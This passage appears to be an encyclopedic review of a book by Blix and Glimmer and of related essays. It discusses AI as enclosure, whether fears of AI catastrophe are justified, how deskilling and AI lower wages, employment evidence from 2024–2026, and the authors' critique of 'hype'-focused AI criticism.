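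Enclosure originally meant converting common land into private property, above all in England, where villagers lost fields they had used for grazing animals and gathering wood. Blix and Glimmer apply the word to training data. People wrote an enormous amount of text that anyone could read, and companies have turned it into products they own, without paying the writers. Blix admits that "the internet still exists", but says it reappears inside the machines. Blix and Glimmer released their own book under a licence that lets anyone share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes.

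Villarreal rejects the comparison, arguing that nobody has fenced anything off because the text usually stays where it was. Many models, including some of the most advanced, are also free to download. Villarreal finds it strange for left-wing authors to defend intellectual property, which is itself a way of fencing things off.

Other writers find enclosure a useful comparison. Maximilian Kasy uses it in a book about AI to explain why AI calls for political analysis when breakfast cereal, which consumers can simply refuse to buy, does not. Autor (2026), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that Kasy's comparison answers this question "brilliantly". But Kasy is concerned with who controls data, computing power, expertise and energy. Chips and electricity resemble land in that if one company uses them, another can't. Text is different, because a model can learn from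 an article and leave it intact for the next reader.

Villarreal is therefore right on the central point. Unlike the villagers, who lost the use of their land, the writers can still use their text. They can complain that others profit from their work without asking or paying them, which is a serious grievance but a different one. The comparison would be more accurate if websites closed their archives to keep AI companies out, or if people stopped writing in public because chatbots had taken their readers.

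Blix and Glimmer also argue that AI systems resemble bureaucracies and share an ancestry with neoliberal theory. Blix mentions that the paper introducing the perceptron, an early neural network, cites Friedrich Hayek, the economist most closely associated with neoliberalism. The paper does cite Hayek, but the work it cites is his book on psychology, *The Sensory Order*. Hayek described both minds and markets as orders that nobody designs, which gives the two subjects some connection but does not show that neural networks inherited his politics.

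The last item on the list, the sense that there is no alternative, takes its wording from a slogan of Margaret Thatcher, British prime minister in the 1980s. Blix complains that politicians have treated climate science as negotiable and economists' advice as a law of nature, when societies can change how their economies work but not how carbon dioxide warms the atmosphere. The public learned to defer to experts. Now the experts on AI admit that they don't fully understand it, which leaves only the machine to consult, since it can talk. Blix thinks this is how people go from believing that there is no alternative to capitalism to fearing that there will be no alternative to whatever the AI wants. A Working Library finds the same threat in the advice to learn AI or be left behind, because anyone who gives it is admitting that many people will be left behind.

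The remaining three chapters are about how AI is used. Chapter three covers oppression and control, including surveillance and its errors. Chapter four covers the economy, where employers use AI to automate supervision and reduce wages in the name of productivity, as Blix and Glimmer put it in a passage quoted by A Working Library. In chapter five, they ask professionals which side they are on. Blix hopes that professionals will join the labour movement, because AI threatens both their pay and the quality of work they are proud of. Blix suggests that bodies such as bar associations could become places to organise, and expects the right to win professionals over if the left doesn't.

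### Whether the fear is justified

Villarreal's most important objection is that Blix and Glimmer never take the arguments for AI risk seriously. Their introduction bears this out. They quote a *Time* article predicting that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and describe in some detail its illustration of a circuit diagram growing into a mushroom cloud, but they do not give the article's reasons.

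Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has since written a book on the subject with Nate Soares. According to the magazine Arc, Yudkowsky puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.5% and Soares above 95%, and both want a worldwide ban on research into the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky argues that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it might have another use for the atoms they are made of. That argument cannot justify nearly so much confidence, but anyone who wants to reject it has to find a mistake in it rather than point to the social class of the people who believe it.

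Explaining why a fear resonates cannot settle whether it is justified. Someone who has lived through a flood may worry more than the neighbours do when it rains, but finding out whether the river will rise requires measuring it. Blix and Glimmer seem to accept this when they write that their subject is why people react to AI as they do. Elsewhere, though, they tell readers to fight capitalism and not "imaginary future AI overlords". Interpreting nightmares can't establish that the overlords are imaginary, because that depends on the machines.

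The question has also become more pressing since the book came out. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman used to agree with critics who called AI a con. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) explains that he changed his mind because those critics had been wrong about AI's progress for a decade, while the people with the wildest predictions had been right. Being right about how fast AI improves makes it harder to dismiss their forecasts as a reflection of anxieties about something else, though it doesn't make them right about extinction.

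In the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Blix and Glimmer could argue that the signatories are professionals who see their own jobs threatened. But many people at these companies own shares in them and could lose a lot of money in a slowdown, and they also know the systems better than almost anyone else. The letter is consistent with both the class reading, in which the signatories fear for their status, and the view that the danger is real.

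The signatories' appeal to a government does fit another part of the book very well. An obvious reason for it is that a company that slows down alone will lose ground to its rivals. The ExxonMobil executive who wants to drill less faces the same problem. If Blix and Glimmer are right about that executive, the head of an AI company who believed the next model was dangerous would be under the same pressure to build it.

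## Essays and interviews on wages, surveillance and hype, 2025 to 2026

A month before the book came out, the socialist magazine Jacobin published an article by Blix and Glimmer, *Tech Workers Can Still Fight Silicon Valley's Overlords* (February 2025). It opens with Donald Trump's second inauguration, where technology billionaires and chief executives paid extra to sit close to the president. Most of their companies had sided with centrist Democrats until recently. Blix and Glimmer tell the companies' employees that they can still bring Silicon Valley to a halt.

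Blix discussed the book on Liberal Currents' podcast *Half the Answer #11* (2025), released on 9 May, and the same month in a This Machine Kills episode called "AI is the Demon God of Capital". That title adapts a phrase that Blix and Glimmer attribute to the Luddites, the English textile workers who destroyed machines in the early nineteenth century. Blix also spoke on Mél Hogan's podcast The Data Fix, to Convergence Magazine in the summer, and to Brian Merchant, a journalist who has written a history of the Luddites, for the newsletter *Blood in the Machine*.

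Blix and Glimmer set out their main arguments in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, a 2025 essay for the online magazine Liberal Currents. Around August, Blix returned to the magazine's podcast for *Half the Answer #27*, an episode on how critics talk about AI. On 23 April 2026, Blix joined the AI Skeptics Reading Group's online discussion of the book.

Most of this work is about what AI does to pay.

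### The machinist's wage

Blix takes the idea of deskilling from Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) and told Convergence Magazine that anyone who wants to read only one book about AI should probably read that one. Blix uses the term to mean changing a job so that the employer no longer has to pay a skilled worker's wage, regardless of what the worker still knows.

The example is a machinist who cuts complicated metal parts. In the 1940s this took long experience with a lathe, and few people could do it, so machinists could demand good wages. Over the following decades, employers brought in machines that calculate the cutting path from a digital model of the part. Employers can now hire people without the machinist's skill, even if the machinist has lost none of it.

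Suppose that the machinist earns $30 an hour and makes one object an hour. A new machine could either double the machinist's speed or let the employer pay half as much:

| | Hourly wage | Objects per hour | Labour cost per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $30 | 1 | $30 |
| Twice the speed | $30 | 2 | $15 |
| Half the wage | $15 | 1 | $15 |

Blix concludes that deskilling and real gains in productivity look identical on a balance sheet, although deskilling makes the worker poor and productivity gains leave the worker's wage unchanged. A company that invests wherever costs fall will therefore pay for either one as readily as the other.

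Doubling the speed of work and halving the wage reduce the cost of each object equally only if labour is the only cost. Suppose a worker earns $30 an hour and makes one object an hour, and the workshop and its machines cost another $10 an hour. Each object then costs $40. Doubling the speed brings that down to $20, while halving the wage brings it down to $25. An employer with expensive equipment therefore has a reason to prefer speed, but one machine can both speed up the work and lower the wage.

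Somebody also has to design the new machine, and that person's pay goes up. Blix points out that an employer will not pay the designer $20 more to save $15 on machinists, so the raise has to be smaller than the savings. From this he infers "an overall structure of impoverishment", with a widening gap between the few who design tools and the many who use them. This inference is too quick, because the calculation covers only one employer's wage bill. If competition forces the employer to pass the savings on as lower prices, other workers benefit.

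Deskilling also repeats itself. Machinists once gained from making the machines that deskilled other people, and were later deskilled themselves. Blix thinks AI extends deskilling to work that was previously too varied to be worth mechanising. Nobody would have built a machine to write one particular legal brief, but a language model can attempt any legal brief.

### How a worse product can lower pay

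Blix and Glimmer argue in Liberal Currents that AI can lower wages even if it does the work badly. They compare it to IKEA furniture and fast fashion, which sold because they were cheap, even though some of the furniture doesn't survive a house move. In the Convergence interview, Blix illustrated this with figures of 20% lower quality at an 80% lower price. The organiser of the AI Skeptics Reading Group remembered a similar line from The Data Fix, "70% as good for 20% of the price".

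Suppose a client considers a translation worth $100 and pays a translator that much. A program can then produce a version for $20 that the client considers worth $70. The client would gain $50 by using the program and nothing by paying the translator $100, so the translator can keep the job only by charging $50 or less. If the translator accepts $50, the program has halved the translator's pay without replacing anyone.

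Blix and Glimmer therefore stress the "able" in "replaceable". They argue that a manager who says AI could do the job is making a threat, and they compare it to the meetings at which American employers warn staff against forming a union. The threat works only if the client can use a mediocre translation, which is more likely for a product description than for a contract. It also weakens if enough translators leave for other work, because those who stay can then raise their prices again.

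A company can also change a professional's job without eliminating it. On This Machine Kills, Blix imagined a therapist who watches ten chatbot conversations at once and has a few seconds to stop anything inappropriate. Blix said that therapy had not reached this point. The writer Cory Doctorow quoted the passage in Pluralistic's *AI turns Amazon coders into Amazon warehouse workers* (2025) as an example of what he calls a "reverse centaur", a person who has to assist a machine. Doctorow's real-life example came from *The New York Times*' interviews with Amazon programmers, who said they now spent their time checking AI-written code. They said managers had not ordered them to use AI but had set targets nobody could meet without it.

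Doctorow later used the term in the title of a book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* (2026) is about the book. According to Blix, the book opens with Doctorow listening to that podcast episode.

Villarreal, who reviewed the book in May 2025, doubts that employers mainly use AI in the way Blix and Glimmer describe. Villarreal thinks employers speed up the workers they already have and keep fewer of them, for example in software engineering, rather than simply bringing the least capable workers up to standard. Villarreal agrees that this harms workers, but thinks the harm comes more from lost jobs than from lost skill, and that the product need not get worse. The Amazon programmers fit this account at least as well as Blix's, since they were still skilled and their employer wanted more from them.

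### Evidence on jobs and pay

The two accounts lead to different predictions about hiring beginners. Blix and Glimmer suggest that junior programmers may in future be people with a few weeks' training in writing prompts, whom companies can pay as unskilled workers, in which case companies should be hiring plenty of beginners. Companies should instead be hiring fewer if Villarreal is right that experienced staff with AI can do the beginners' work too.

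So far the figures support Villarreal. *No Widespread Displacement...*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), found employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. The Canadian evidence is a reason for caution. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026, and youth hiring there also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI.

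None of these figures measures wages. One would expect a stable headcount if AI lowered pay without replacing anyone, but also if AI had no effect at all.

Two older studies did look at earnings. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations with official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) found that freelancers in exposed occupations on an online platform lost about 5% of their monthly earnings after ChatGPT came out. The difference makes sense if bargaining power matters as much as Blix thinks. Freelancers negotiate a price for every job, while most Danish employees have a contract and many belong to a union. But both studies cover only the first year or two of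 chatbots, and part of the freelancers' loss came from getting fewer jobs.

More recent evidence on pay comes largely from workers' own reports. In September 2025, Merchant published accounts by illustrators and graphic designers who said that clients and bosses were using AI to pay them less. Merchant has since interviewed hundreds of workers, and describes employers using AI as leverage to deskill them in the Carnegie Endowment podcast *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026). These accounts show that the threat Blix describes is real in some workplaces, but not how common it is, because Merchant looks for people AI has harmed and an illustrator whose income rose has little reason to come forward.

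Wages are only part of what makes a job good or bad. Crooked Timber's *AI and the reshuffling of labor* (2026) predicts more bad jobs because employers can use AI to instruct and control people in more and more fields, even if AI also takes over some boring tasks. A union representative gave the example of nurses who no longer have to write up conversations with patients.

### What better models change

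When Blix and Glimmer wrote the essay, they expected models to stay "just so-so", or at least thought that so-so models would be enough to do the damage. That description is out of date, because by late 2026 the best models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades.

The wage argument still holds despite this, and for many jobs it becomes stronger. If the program in the translation example improves until its work is worth $95 to the client and still costs $20, the translator can charge no more than $25. Wages can fall even when the tool is good. Blix and Glimmer needed the point about mediocre quality only to answer people who thought a bad tool was harmless.

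The comparison with IKEA has aged less well. Somebody who wants a table that lasts can still pay a carpenter, and Blix and Glimmer expected something similar for intellectual work, with the middle of the market disappearing and "not full automation". But if a model does the work better than most professionals, customers have no reason to pay more for a human to do it, and employers may actually replace workers rather than just threaten to.

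That has not happened even in programming, where AI is especially capable. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't, in an essay that a programmer's weblog linked to in June 2026 (Willison, 2026). If they are right, skilled people will keep some of their bargaining power for longer than Blix or Villarreal fears.

### Why professionals might organise

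Blix's interest in professionals follows from the machinist example. Nineteenth-century socialists expected factories to push everyone towards the same low wage, which would show workers that they had the same interests. Deskilling instead created new, better-paid jobs for people who designed and ran the tools. Blix suggests thinking of the middle class as people who earn extra because their work helps to deskill others. They had little economic reason to oppose the system, but AI is now giving them one.

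Many teachers and therapists have accepted lower wages for work they find meaningful, so pay is not their only concern. Blix thinks a doctor with no interest in socialism may still join a campaign for patients to get proper care, and that organisers should start with that issue.

In the United States, 14.7% of workers in professional and related occupations already belong to a union, compared with about 10% of all employees (Damage Magazine, 2026). That is encouraging for Blix, but it also makes unions vulnerable if AI eliminates professional jobs. The magazine calculates that if AI eliminated 30% of these jobs today, unions would lose 1.65 million members and the overall unionisation rate would fall to 8.9%.

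There is also a tension with the Jacobin article. Programmers could stop Silicon Valley because companies can't easily replace them, and Doctorow gives the same reason for their high salaries and pleasant offices. If deskilling works as Blix describes, it takes away this power by making programmers easier to replace. Blix's argument is therefore a better reason to organise soon than to expect organising to succeed.

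### The case against "hype"

Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that an AI tool can do, or soon will do, something it can't. They agree that there is a lot of it, but they object to critics who make it their main argument. Most of the harm, they argue, would continue even if every advertisement were honest.

Blix and Glimmer's first example is propaganda. During the 2024 election campaign, Trump posted an AI-generated picture of a speaker addressing a rally under a Soviet flag, to attack Kamala Harris. Such a picture can work even if nobody believes exaggerated claims about AI. Blix and Glimmer also argue that models can never tell truth from falsehood, because they contain only text and have no access to the world it describes. That is too strong, since a model that runs a program and corrects it after it fails is responding to something other than text it has learned. But this makes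 little difference to propaganda, because a model that can recognise a falsehood can still produce one on request.

Their most original example is a surveillance programme, the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke". According to Blix and Glimmer, it uses AI to search social media for speech that the government dislikes, and then cancels the visas of the people it finds. Such a system will make mistakes. Blix and Glimmer argue that it serves the government's purposes anyway, whereas a critic of hype would say that it doesn't work as advertised. They think the government wants more deportations, and a wrongly cancelled visa can lead to one. They also think the government wants foreign students to keep quiet, and that the mistakes help it achieve this.

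Blix explained this to Convergence Magazine by comparing it with Chinese censorship, which he said he knew little about. When censors search for particular words, people learn which ones to avoid and use euphemisms. But if a system might flag anything that sounds vaguely related to Palestine, nobody can tell what is safe to say, and cautious people avoid the whole subject.

The argument requires mistakes that cluster around a forbidden topic, because if the system picked people entirely at random, staying silent would protect nobody. Blix and Glimmer offer no measurements of how students reacted. The version of the essay on Blix's website adds two cases to show that the government doesn't mind being wrong. Immigration agents arrested Mahmoud Khalil over a student visa and carried on after learning that he was a permanent resident. The government also deported Kilmar Abrego Garcia illegally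 and, when Blix and Glimmer wrote, was refusing to bring him back. Both cases support the point about the government, but they don't connect either one to an error by an AI system.

Blix and Glimmer make a similar argument about facial recognition. They cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, as evidence that the technology misidentifies Black people more often than white people, though the study tested programs that guess a person's gender, not programs that match a face to a name. Blix and Glimmer argue that when people know which group the errors will affect but not which individuals, everyone in the group has reason to be afraid.

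Villarreal thinks this emphasis on errors is a trap. If statistics can reveal a bias, developers can probably remove it once there is enough pressure, and the police will then have an accurate system and an answer to their critics. Blix and Glimmer say in the essay that a perfect system would still serve a racist institution, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But Villarreal's warning also applies to the visa example. A better language model would detect the euphemisms that get past a list of banned words, and students would then have good reason to fear the system because it was accurate.

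The critics Blix and Glimmer name are Emily Bender, co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, and the sociologist Alex Hanna. The two pairs disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Blix and Glimmer agree with Bender and Hanna that predictions of automation are a form of advertising, and they acknowledge that most critics of hype also care about its political effects. They add that the advertising is aimed at investors and employers, while workers hear the same predictions as a threat, which telling them the predictions are exaggerated doesn't remove.

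Cayden Mak, who interviewed Blix for Convergence Magazine, objected that hype is hard to separate from the politics because so much of it exists to make AI look inevitable. Blix and Glimmer's own account of wages supports this objection. If an employer can hold down pay just by raising the possibility of replacement, workers who know the tool can't do their job are in a better position to refuse. Criticism of hype like Bender and Hanna's helps them in that negotiation. It doesn't help when the tool can do the job, or can do it well enough for the price, and this has become true of more jobs since 2025.
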